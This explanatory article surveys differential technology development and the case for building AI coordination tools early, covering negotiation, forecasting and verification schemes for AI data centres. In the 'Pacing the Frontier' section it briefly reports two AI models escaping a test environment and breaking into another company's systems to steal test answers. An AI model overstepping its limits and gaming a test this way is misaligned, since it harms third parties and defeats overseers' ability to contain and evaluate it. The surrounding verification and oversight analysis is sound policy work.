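# Building AI coordination tools early as a differential technology strategy

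## What differential technology development means

Differential technology development is a strategy for reducing the dangers of new technology by changing the order in which technologies arrive. Its supporters want to speed up protective technologies, and sometimes delay dangerous ones, so that the protection is already in use when the danger appears. Researchers who study catastrophic risk developed the idea with engineered pathogens, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence in mind. Some writers on AI now apply it to coordination tools, which are AI systems and related devices that rival companies or governments could use to negotiate agreements, check that the other side is keeping them, or establish the facts. These writers want the tools working before AI can do large-scale harm, for instance by carrying out cyberattacks on its own or helping someone build a weapon.

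The basic idea is much older than AI. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg identifies the school of Mo Zi, in China's Warring States period, as a possible first case. Its members spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical. The modern term dates from 2002.

### Bostrom's definition and its restatement

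In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) proposed that people "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speed up helpful ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. He argued that a world of many independent powers probably cannot suppress a technology that has large commercial potential and needs no rare materials or big factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could destroy humanity if the banned technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild. People do, however, have some influence over how fast various technologies develop, and perhaps over their sequence. In biotechnology, Bostrom's proposal meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. In nanotechnology, it meant deploying defences before many independent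 powers could attack.

Bostrom may have dismissed bans too quickly. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) compares them to the locks on a house, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Nielsen also suggests that public opposition made some kinds of nuclear technology so expensive to pursue that they were never developed. On this view, bans are part of differential technology development because they can slow dangerous technologies.

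Sandbrink, Hobbs and three colleagues, including Sandberg, gave the idea its first full academic treatment in *Differential technology development* (2022), twenty years after Bostrom proposed it. They defined it as "leveraging risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". This definition shifts attention from whether a single technology is good or bad to how having one technology early changes the risk from another. They modelled the approach on climate policy, in which governments have deliberately advanced low-emission technologies to limit the damage from fossil fuels. They also thought the approach could still help late in the spread of a harmful technology.

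The paper's claims became more modest as it was revised. In the December 2023 abstract, Sandbrink and colleagues described the approach as one way to generate policy options, which then need wider consideration, and said it does not replace broader governance of innovation. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the peer-reviewed version, replaced the approach's original name with the one in its title, but the content is much the same.

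### The technology completion conjecture

A natural objection is that changing the order in which technologies arrive achieves nothing if they all arrive eventually. Bostrom himself proposed a version of this premise, the technology completion conjecture. It holds that as long as scientific and technological effort does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Sandberg illustrates it with Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s; engineers had built most of it by 1991. The conjecture cannot be literally true of every machine, since far more machines are possible than finite resources could ever produce. Sandberg finds this complaint uninteresting, because what matters is whether a civilisation can get any significant capability that someone in it wants.

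The history of prohibition gives the conjecture some support. Sandberg reviewed many attempts to restrict technologies, from Canada's ban on margarine to American export controls on encryption, and found none that was completely effective. The encryption controls failed largely because code is so easy to copy. Some bans did better. A 1995 United Nations protocol banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle, and most countries' bans on human reproductive cloning have held, apparently because hardly anyone wants it. Bans tend to work where a technology needs large, visible infrastructure, where few people want it, or where one body makes the decisions.

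If the conjecture is right and both the dangerous technology and its remedy are coming, the order in which they arrive still determines how long people live with the danger unprotected. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the dangerous technology arrives in year 10, the protection arrives in year 14, and each year without protection carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe over the four exposed years is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. If the protection arrives three years earlier, the world ends up with the same two technologies but has only one exposed year, and the chance falls to 2%.

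In this simple picture, delaying the danger by three years would work just as well, because only the gap between the danger and the protection matters. The real case is probably less symmetrical. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents a formal model of how fast to scale up a technology that may prove harmful. In one extension, a bad technology can become good at some rate, which falls (or at least does not rise) as the technology spreads. Slower scaling then allows more time and also keeps the problem at a size where repair is easier. The calculation above also overstates the strategy's benefits by assuming that the protection works fully on the day it arrives.

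Sandberg adds that technologies that arrive early attract investment, set standards, gather users and influence the first regulations, all of which later rivals must overcome. He also argues that vaccines did not have to come after long sea voyages. Had they come first, they could have prevented the pandemics that European ships carried to the Americas.

### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

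Sandbrink and colleagues, and Sandberg after them, sort protective technologies into three types by how they act on the risk.

- **Safety technologies** modify the risky technology itself. Carbon capture, which cuts the emissions of a fossil-fuel power plant, is one.
- **Defensive technologies** leave the risky technology basically as it is and reduce the harm it does. Sandberg's example is the seat belt.
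- **Substitute technologies** deliver the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

Sandberg counts tools for monitoring compliance, "such as trustworthy verification methods", among the safety technologies. He places them alongside permissive action links, the coded locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s to prevent unauthorised use. Even a mandatory protective technology can fail to protect anyone. According to Sandberg, military resentment delayed the locks' real implementation for years after they became mandatory, and officers may have set the codes to all zeros.

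Tools for negotiation and forecasting fit the three types less well. They influence the decisions of the people who control a dangerous technology, rather than changing the technology or protecting anyone from it. They can still count as differential technology development if "technology" is defined broadly. When Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues announced their paper online, they saw merit in a definition that includes methods, techniques and the design of institutions.

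It is harder to tell which technologies are protective at all. Nielsen gives the example of a missile shield, which may make a country readier to strike first because it is safe from retaliation, even though the shield looks purely defensive. He reports that well-informed people have told him brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, and others that they are obviously offensive. Opinion also shifts over time. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies worth having early, partly because it could help to build defences against nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now regard work on superintelligence as differential development. He suggests only caution and regular reassessment by independent evaluators, but he thinks the matter is urgent because funders already pay for work under this label.

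Bostrom and Nielsen disagree about surveillance. Bostrom recommended pursuing it vigorously, arguing that it makes necessary regulation easier to enforce, while Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. The same disagreement applies to coordination tools that verify agreements, because verifying an agreement means watching somebody.

### Buterin's d/acc

In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin (2023), co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, responded to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Buterin shared much of the manifesto's enthusiasm for faster progress but wanted the acceleration to be selective. He named his programme d/acc, where "acc" is short for acceleration and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. He credited the core idea to differential technology development and described d/acc as a re-branding of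 it with more weight on liberal and democratic values.

Buterin divides defence into four domains, two physical and two digital. For large-scale physical defence, he favours resilient infrastructure, such as the satellite internet that kept Ukraine connected during the war. Small-scale physical defence is biological and includes air filtering, early detection of epidemics, and vaccines that local laboratories can make quickly. He separates the two digital domains by how easily reasonable people could agree on who the attacker is. He uses "cyber defense" for cases where everyone can agree, such as a thief breaking into someone's online wallet, and "info defense" for cases where they might well not, such as a misleading post on social media. His examples of info defense include Community Notes, a system on the social network X that displays corrections when users across the political spectrum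 approve of them, and prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts.

Buterin admits that he stretches his categories somewhat here. Some of what he lists under info defense involves no attacker. For example, the website pol.is helps divided communities find points of agreement. Its purpose is much closer to that of negotiation and shared-epistemics tools (AI for forecasting, fact-checking and analysis that several parties can rely on) than to defense.

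Buterin's larger departure from Bostrom is his demand that plans for saving the world not concentrate power. He saw too many that gave a small group extreme and opaque control and trusted it to use that control well. To show how little people liked such plans, he ran nine Twitter polls asking whether respondents would rather see one body monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year head start or see everyone wait ten years. Most respondents chose the delay in all nine. The polls were small and self-selected, so they are weak evidence about the public, though the results were nearly the same whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body.

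Buterin's *d/acc* (2025), written a little over a year later, explains why the programme needs decentralisation, defence and acceleration together by considering what happens when each is missing. Decentralised progress that doesn't favour defence makes attack easy, so either catastrophe remains a constant risk or a protector takes power and keeps it. Centrally controlled defence fails when the central authority is itself the danger. Defence without acceleration gives up the benefits of growth and rewards whoever cheats. The essay also responds to critics who think powerful AI is too close for this approach to work. In that case, Buterin accepts legal liability and even a temporary cut in the world's computing power.

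By Buterin's standard, a verification tool must both reduce risk and work without assuming that the people who run it are, as he puts it, the good guys. A monitoring network controlled by one government could meet Bostrom's definition but not Buterin's.

### The same idea applied to uses of AI

*AI Tools for Existential Security*, published by the research organisation Forethought in March 2025, applies the idea within AI, to the order in which particular applications are developed. It sorts these applications into three classes. Epistemic applications, such as forecasting systems and automated fact-checkers, help people see what is coming and what is true. Coordination-enabling applications help groups act together, for example by negotiating on their behalf or verifying treaties. Risk-targeted applications address a specific danger, for example by automating research on AI safety or screening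 for pandemic pathogens. This reference treats both of the first two classes as coordination tools, because a forecast that two rivals trust can bring their expectations into line, which is often a large part of reaching an agreement.

Forethought concedes that the market will produce most valuable applications before long. In some cases, deliberate effort, such as gathering training data or preparing institutions to adopt a tool, might make an application available only weeks or months sooner. But when AI is improving quickly, a few months can determine whether a protective capability arrives before the danger it is meant to counter.

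Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes this agenda as d/acc specialised to AI and focused on existential risk, and also as the speeding-up half of differential technology development. Forethought leaves the slowing-down half mostly to others, for two reasons. First, nearly everyone can support faster progress on a beneficial tool, whereas delaying someone's product creates opponents. Second, one willing group is enough to build something, while a delay fails as soon as one developer ignores it. Sandberg similarly argues that a protective project can go ahead even if most funders wrongly reject it.

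Builders can act alone just as easily when they have misjudged a tool. Forethought itself warns that some coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power.

"AI verification" can mean two things in this literature. In Forethought's example, an AI system does the verifying, acting as an arms inspector that both sides can trust not to leak the secrets it sees. The treaty might cover missiles or pathogens rather than AI. In other proposals, AI developers are the ones being verified, and the equipment may contain no AI. Buterin discusses registering AI hardware and verifying its location, and also suggests a chip that would shut down industrial AI machines unless three international bodies each signed a permission every week.

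The two can overlap, since an AI inspector could audit an AI company, but they have different timing problems. An AI inspector can't be built until AI is capable and trustworthy enough for the job, and by then the same progress may have produced the dangerous capabilities. A location check on a chip needs engineering, factories and political consent, and work on those can start without further advances in AI.

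## Why coordination tools are singled out for early investment

Supporters of coordination tools want to fund them early because the tools could help with many dangers at once, whereas a vaccine protects against one disease. The tools could do this by helping rivals reach agreements they trust, so that they can take precautions none of them would take alone. The argument has four premises.

1. Competition pushes AI developers and states to move faster than they would choose to move together.
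2. They fail to agree on a slower pace partly because they hold private information, distrust each other and have limited capacity to negotiate.
3. Tools can relieve these causes.
4. Better coordination would then help with many other risks.

The first premise has much better support than the third.

### Competitive pressure

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by employees of the leading AI companies, says that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down on its own. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* that experts explain this pressure by saying a company that slowed alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

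Competitors can end up with a result that none of them wanted. Suppose two developers would both rather spend an extra year testing their systems than release them now. If one waits, the other takes the market by releasing, and if one releases, the other has to release too or fall behind. So both release now, though both would have preferred to keep testing.

The premise assumes that developers would slow down if the others did. Some of their leaders say they would. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, a leading developer, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. But public approval commits them to little, and Karpf doubts that the industry will restrain itself.

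### Fearon's account of costly conflict

The second premise draws on the study of war. War harms both sides, so some settlement should leave both better off than fighting. The political scientist James Fearon asked why leaders so often fail to find one. According to a footnote in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, his answer was that leaders often have trouble sharing information or making reliable commitments.

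An example with invented numbers illustrates the information problem. Two sides have 100 to divide, and each would lose 10 by fighting over it. A side that thinks it would win with probability *p* expects to get 100*p* − 10 from the contest, so it will refuse any deal that gives it less. If each side puts its chance of winning at 0.7, each demands at least 60, and no deal is possible because the demands total 120. If each puts its chance at 0.55, each will accept 45, so any split that gives the first side between 45 and 55 works.

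Both sides are still slightly overconfident in the second case, since their true chances must add up to 1. They can still reach a deal because a contest would destroy 20, and avoiding that loss leaves room for some error. With a loss of this size, a deal is possible whenever the two estimates add up to 1.2 or less.

| Each side's estimate of its chance | Cost of the contest to each | Least each will accept | Possible deals |
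|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | 60 | None |
| 0.6 | 10 | 50 | An even split only |
| 0.55 | 10 | 45 | 45 to 55 for the first side |
| 0.55 | 2 | 53 | None |

The last row matters for AI because two developers with fairly sensible views of their own chances will still race if they expect to lose little by racing. Persuading them that a race could end in disaster would make a deal possible again, even if neither changed its mind about who was ahead.

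Sharing information doesn't easily correct mistaken estimates. Each side can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other's claims. Proof can also weaken the side that gives it. An AI company that let a rival examine its best unreleased model would show that it was ahead but lose some of its lead.

Commitment problems can prevent a deal even when both sides agree on every fact. Suppose two sides dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whether or not it wins. Each has an even chance of winning today, and they agree to divide the 100 equally next year. By then, one side will have grown stronger and will have a 0.8 chance of winning. Fighting will then be worth 70 to that side, so it will insist on at least 70 whatever it promised, leaving the weaker side at most 30. The weaker side can foresee this, and fighting today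 is worth 40 to it, so it fights now.

AI development may be unusually prone to this problem. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build the next generation. If that continues, a small lead could become a large one within months, and a leader's promise to share the benefits later would be hard to believe.

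Fearon's theory is about war, and a race between AI companies differs from a war in at least two ways. It has more participants, and much of the harm may fall on people who take no part in the bargaining.

### What the tools could relieve

Forethought matches tools to these causes fairly closely. Forecasts that both parties trust would help with mistaken estimates. In the example above, moving each side's estimate from 0.7 to 0.6 would be just enough for a deal, even if the two sides still did not fully agree.

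To deal with private information, Forethought proposes AI systems that process each side's secrets confidentially, and monitoring that could detect someone building a weapon but wouldn't intrude as ordinary surveillance does. A developer could then prove claims about its systems without handing them over.

Treaty verification addresses distrust. Forethought has in mind an agreement that every decision-maker would accept if they could trust the others to follow it. Verification should help there if it catches a breach early enough for the other side to respond. It does less for the weaker side in the commitment example, which already knows that its rival will break the promise. That side would benefit from an agreement that stops the rival from growing so strong in the first place, with verification that the rival is keeping to it. An agreement to limit the pace of AI development could work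 this way. Forethought also mentions AI systems with the power to enforce some treaty terms, which would address the problem more directly but require much more trust in the AI.

The remaining cause is limited capacity to negotiate, which doesn't arise in an example with two sides and one number to settle. Real negotiations can involve dozens of parties and issues, and negotiators run out of time. Forethought imagines tools that explore a large range of possible agreements and examine what different coalitions might think of each.

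These arguments are about what coordination tools could do. Neither Forethought nor 80,000 Hours cites a case in which such a tool has led rival AI developers to an agreement they would otherwise have missed, so the third premise is weaker than the first.

### "AI for societal uplift"

Supporters rank coordination above other good uses of AI because of the fourth premise. Forethought divides dealing with a large risk into three steps: identifying the problem, coordinating on a strategy and carrying it out. A group that can't coordinate will struggle with pandemics and new weapons as well as with AI.

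The AI researcher Raymond Douglas takes this premise furthest in *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*. He observes that almost nobody wants the world to end. If people end it anyway, he reasons, they will have failed at collective action, at steering their institutions or at working out what was true. He supposes that a society good enough at all three could largely eliminate the risk of destroying itself, perhaps permanently.

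Douglas thinks AI makes so large an improvement possible. He expects the progress that makes AI more dangerous to also allow unprecedented coordination and automate some research in fields such as game theory and political science. He therefore suggests that massively increasing collective reasoning might deserve higher priority than technical alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. A society that could hold back for as long as it needed would have no deadline for solving alignment.

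His argument also supports starting early. Much of the progress reinforces itself, since people who reason and coordinate better are more likely to see the value of improving further. Douglas thought society was already making poor use of the models it had. He guessed that Claude 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, might be good enough for any tool that everyone would need. More advanced AI might be necessary for international agreements or oversight of AI companies, but far fewer people would have to adopt those tools. Developers have released much stronger models since then.

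Readers found several weak points, and Douglas conceded some of them. One reader doubted that any level of coordination could make a society permanently safe. Douglas agreed that a more feasible goal was a tipping point after which people could keep solving problems as they came up. Another objected that ignorance might cause a catastrophe, for example if a developer failed to understand what its system would do. Douglas accepted that he had not addressed this. A catastrophe could therefore happen even if everyone cooperated and nobody wanted it.

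A third reader compared AI tools with the internet. Someone in 1980 who heard both described would have expected the internet to help coordination and sensible decisions far more than AI tools, but it made things both better and worse. Douglas expects current language models to have similarly mixed effects by default. But he thinks AI tools have some advantages. The typical head of a leading AI lab is at least somewhat worried about causing human extinction, while the head of a social media company may not mind a product that is bad for the world overall. Much also depends on a small number of powerful people, who are easier to reach than the general public. This argument is stronger for tools that help governments and companies make deals than for tools meant to improve public debate.

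Douglas himself raises some of the hardest problems. Some disagreements are real conflicts of values. Some people, for example, would accept a substantial risk from AI if it brought medical advances before they or their families died, and no negotiating tool will reveal a hidden consensus between them and people who reject that risk. He also notes that a dictatorship could easily make a society coherent enough not to destroy itself. He thinks the tricky part is keeping such a society anchored to what is good.

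### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

The most prominent endorsement of the case for early investment came on 28 July 2026, when AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would allow the world to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that capabilities could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control the results.

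The signatories say there is no way to set the pace of AI development across the whole frontier, as opposed to inside one company. They want industry, governments and society to have the option of taking more time to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight.

A statement asking the US for a way to pace AI drew 1,134 signatures from AI staff on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and Nolan put the number above 1,200 a day later. The signatories included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies, according to Stan. It appeared shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging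 Face, to steal the answers to a test they were taking.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of those he had talked to don't want a pause but do want to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support.

The statement is strongest as evidence for the first premise, because the signatories work under the pressure they describe. It supports coordination tools only in general terms, without mentioning AI negotiators or forecasting systems, and "governance tools" could just mean laws and treaties. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave more direct support in a personal comment. He valued the statement for making it common knowledge that coordination mechanisms may be necessary, and he wanted the labs to start designing them before the government became involved.

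In an essay published in September, Amodei says he believes that slowing AI development to allow an extra year or two of alignment research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weaker ones available then. He proposes three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each leading company, having companies in democratic countries coordinate, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

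Amodei calls the first step the key to verifying any commitment about pace. The evaluators, from organisations such as METR, which tests AI models, would have much the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei reported in November that the work had begun (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Because people do this work, at least some verification can start before anyone invents a new device. That counts a little against the claim that missing tools are the main obstacle, at least among companies in one country. Inspectors from a rival state would find it much harder to get such access.

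Official action since July has been only partial. In late September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Both governments said the next exchange would take place no later than November, according to announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). Days later, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

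The signatories requested an international effort to build tools for pacing AI. As described, neither the incident channel nor the audits are such an effort, though the channel could correct some dangerous misunderstandings and audits are a kind of checking.

### Sandberg's conditions

Sandberg gives conditions under which differential technology development is likely to work, three of which come from earlier research on technological fixes for social problems. First, the technology should act directly on the cause of the problem. Second, people should be able to judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Third, research should improve an existing, standardised technical core, because entirely new tools may take too long, fail or remain too specialised to spread.

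One of Sandberg's examples, new encryption that can withstand attacks by quantum computers, meets all three conditions well. It blocks a known kind of attack, researchers can try to break it, and it builds on an established field.

Coordination tools act much less directly. For a tool to reduce the danger from AI, it has to work, rivals have to adopt it, they have to reach an agreement they would otherwise have missed, they have to keep that agreement, and someone has to make good use of the time gained. If each of these five steps had an independent 80% chance of success (another invented figure), all five would succeed about a third of the time. The tools might still be worth funding, but they would be much less reliable than a seat belt.

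Some tools meet the second condition more clearly than others. Engineers can measure how often a verification tool misses a breach or raises a false alarm, and anyone can score a forecasting system against what later happened. A negotiation tool is harder to judge because it may find a deal that pleases both parties but harms everyone else, and people will disagree about whether that counts as success. Sandberg warns that general-purpose technologies are unpredictable and often have a complex mix of good and bad effects. That warning applies to negotiation tools, since people can use the ability to reach agreements for almost any purpose.

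Coordination tools do better on the third condition because many can build on existing language models or cryptography. But language models are an awkward basis for these tools because they are also the source of much of the danger. 80,000 Hours worries, for example, that work on AI forecasting could make AI systems better at planning, which it regards as a dangerous capability. Some useful tools need much simpler technology. One of Douglas's readers called Community Notes, the correction system on X, probably the most successful recent example.

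Sandberg also expects the strategy to fail where people see the situation as zero-sum, with every gain for one side a loss for the other. In the bargaining example, a contest destroys 20 that the two sides could have shared, so it is not zero-sum. But a government that believes winning the AI race is worth almost any sacrifice may still see the race as zero-sum, and it would have little reason to help build a tool that makes agreement easier.

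Together, the conditions favour verification tools with one narrow job and give the least support to general-purpose negotiators. This is a reason to judge each tool separately rather than assume it deserves early funding just because it helps people coordinate.

### Coordinating on bad ends

Better coordination can also help people do harm, as when companies fix prices or two governments agree to divide a third country between them. 80,000 Hours accepts that groups could use better negotiation or forecasting tools to gain illegitimate advantages, and that the worst cases could include a seizure of power.

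80,000 Hours replies that actors with genuinely malicious intentions are "just not that common". It argues that most harmful decisions happen because people misunderstand a situation, fail to foresee the consequences or miss a solution that would be better for everyone. It therefore expects tools that correct these failures to prevent more harm than they cause, though it presents this as a guess that won't hold for every tool. It also wants the tools to be widely available so that no single group gains a dangerous advantage.

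The reply addresses malice better than it addresses ordinary self-interest. Companies that fix prices usually have nothing against their customers, but the customers are not part of the negotiation. Making the companies better informed would not help the customers, and might help the companies maintain their agreement.

Tools that make commitments binding bring a further danger, because a state could use them to commit itself to threats as well as promises. Forethought warns that such tools could start a race to extort others, or lock humanity into choices before it is wise enough to make them.

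One of Douglas's readers asked why better tools wouldn't produce a few factions, each peaceful and well coordinated internally but wrong about something crucial, and all "at each other's throats". The tools would work as their builders intended within each faction, but conflict between factions could be worse than before. Avoiding this outcome requires tools that rivals are willing to share.

### The objection from incentives

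Some critics think AI companies fail to agree because they profit from racing, so better tools would leave the main problem unsolved. Karpf argues that money steers every emerging technology, and that regulation matters because it changes which uses are profitable. He points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive, Amodei, was calling for a slower pace. Amodei had compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties stand behind them. The same objection can be put in terms of Fearon's model. If the public bears all the costs of a race, two companies that each put their chances of winning at 0.55 will find no deal, however good their tools are. A large enough fine for racing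 would make a deal possible. A regulator would still need to detect violations before it could fine anyone, so penalties and verification tools are partly complements. But on Karpf's argument the penalties are the missing part, and the US administration has shown little interest in them. When it announced the September accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

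## Verification tools and how ready they are

Governments could use the simplest verification tools almost immediately because they consist of inspectors, cameras and satellites. Most tools that check what an AI chip is computing are still being piloted or exist only as proposals.

### How detection changes incentives

A simple game with invented payoffs shows how checking affects the incentive to cheat. Two AI developers promise each other to hold back. Each gets 3 if both keep the promise and 1 if both race. A developer that cheats while the other holds back gets 4 if nobody notices. If the other developer notices, the deal ends, the race resumes and the cheater gets 1.

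Let *d* be the chance that cheating is detected. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − *d*) + 1*d* = 4 − 3*d* on average, while keeping the promise is worth 3. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if 3 ≥ 4 − 3*d*, or when *d* is at least one third.

Without any checking, a developer gets a payoff of 4 from cheating and 3 from keeping the promise. Each developer can work out that the other will cheat, so neither can rely on the promise. A tool that catches only one cheat in three is enough to change this, but the required chance of detection depends heavily on the payoffs.

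| Case | Undetected cheating pays | Detected cheating pays | Required chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 4 | 1 | 33% |
| A secret lead is worth much more | 10 | 1 | 78% |
| A regulator fines detected cheats | 4 | −2 | 17% |
| A false alarm ends the deal 20% of the time | 4 | 1 | 47% |

The second row is probably closer to how governments see advanced AI. If they expect a hidden lead to be decisive, they will want to be nearly certain of catching a cheat. The third row supports Karpf's point about penalties, because a large fine makes up for weaker detection. In the last row, even an honest developer can lose the deal. This lowers the value of honesty to 2.6, so the tool has to catch more cheats.

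The game also assumes that detection comes before the cheater gains anything. A tool that exposes a secret project only after the new model is finished would deter much less.

Better checking has made agreements possible before. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), new ways of verifying missiles towards the end of the Cold War widened the realistic options for arms control, and eventually allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to conclude the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

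### The transparency trade-off

Raising the chance of detection usually means letting the other side see more. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described a trade-off in which enough access to catch cheating may also expose secrets. A government that opens a military data centre to inspectors might reveal what its systems can do and how to attack them. A company might give away the research methods that keep it ahead.

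In the basic game, the deal is worth 2 more to each side than racing, so a side will refuse any inspection that exposes secrets worth more than 2 to it. If raising the chance of detection to one third requires inspection that intrusive, there is no deal, even though both sides would prefer restraint and neither plans to cheat. Harack and colleagues consider this trade-off between detection and secrecy the central political challenge for some of the agreements they studied.

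Concern about revealing sensitive information already affects relations between AI companies and friendly evaluators. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators unusually deep access so that they could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic also had the right to redact the published report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted material.

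This arrangement works for readers who trust METR. The main argument for confidential monitoring is that rival governments may have no evaluator they both trust. In confidential monitoring, a trusted system sees the secret data and reports only the agreed answers. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) explains why software might do this better than people. Human inspectors notice and remember more than their task requires, but both sides can examine every byte of a program to confirm that it keeps and transmits only what the job requires.

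### Checking a data centre step by step

Suppose rivals agree to pause training new AI models but keep running existing ones (inference). Most chips that can do inference can also train models, so an operator who says a data centre is only doing inference needs some way to prove it.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists this among the claims that verification could cover. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, also mentions proving that a company is running a particular model that has passed certain tests, and that a training run is using agreed code and data. A check on the inference claim could combine elements from Amodo, from Harack and colleagues and from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours an international halt to AI development:

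1. The operator declares what its chips are doing, job by job, including which model they are running and for how long.
2. Inspectors count the chips and make sure that all data moving between groups of chips passes through network taps, which are devices that copy traffic without changing it. Continuous monitoring then guards against later tampering.
3. Equipment at the taps turns the traffic into cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string calculated from a piece of data. The string doesn't reveal the data, but anyone who receives the data later can confirm that it is the same. The inspecting side keeps the strings and the operator keeps the data.
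4. The inspecting side picks some of the jobs at random. The operator sends the full data for those jobs, including the model, to a neutral data centre that both sides built and both guard. Computers there compare the data with the commitments, so the operator can't substitute something innocent.
5. The neutral computers run the jobs again and compare the results with the recorded traffic. If the operator was secretly training a model, the job it declared should not reproduce that traffic.
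6. The neutral data centre releases the verdict and wipes its memory.

The inspecting side learns how many chips there are, what the operator declared and whether the samples passed. Amodo wants such schemes to withhold the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training and customer data, test question sets and unrelated details of the building.

Checking a small sample can be enough, because a serious training run would probably require many false declarations. Suppose the neutral computers re-run a random 1% of jobs and always detect any false declaration among them. If an operator misdeclares 41 jobs, the chance of catching at least one is 34%, just over the threshold in the basic game. If the operator misdeclares 500, the chance is more than 99%.

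In practice, two runs of the same AI job can give slightly different numbers even when nobody cheats, so the neutral computers need a limit on how much difference to accept. Chips might also do secret work without sending any of it over the network while it is running. Amodo lists supporting tools that could help with this: power monitors, and a proof of secure erasure, which shows that a chip's memory holds nothing hidden.

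Some researchers worry that the field is focusing too much on verifying inference. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, points out that inference checks suit a complete pause on training. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is probably harder technically, but it would allow some training to continue, which governments might find easier to accept.

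A coarser scheme checks how a company divides its computing power. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report how much computing power they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, with outside auditors checking the figures. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the records this would need. Each company would keep a database of all its workloads, measured in GPU-hours (GPUs are the chips that do most AI work). In their example, a company that agrees to a slower pace cuts AI capabilities research from 66% to 20% of its computing power.

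Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company limited to using 20% for research could secretly use 26%, or 30% more than it had agreed to. That might still be acceptable if the alternative is 66%.

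### An AI auditor that reports only agreed answers

Re-running a computing job can show that an operator ran the program it declared, but checking whether a biology laboratory is working towards a weapon requires someone to read and understand the laboratory's records. Forethought proposes having an AI system do this.

The two sides would first agree on a short list of questions, such as whether a laboratory has worked on making a particular pathogen spread more easily. Both would examine the AI auditor and the software around it. They would then run the auditor on sealed hardware, where it would read one side's data and answer only the agreed questions. The hardware would delete everything except the answers.

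One verification tool, confidential computing, is already built into recent AI chips, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations. It lets parties run a program on private data and see only the result. In a demonstration Harack describes, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without any of them having to reveal its own data.

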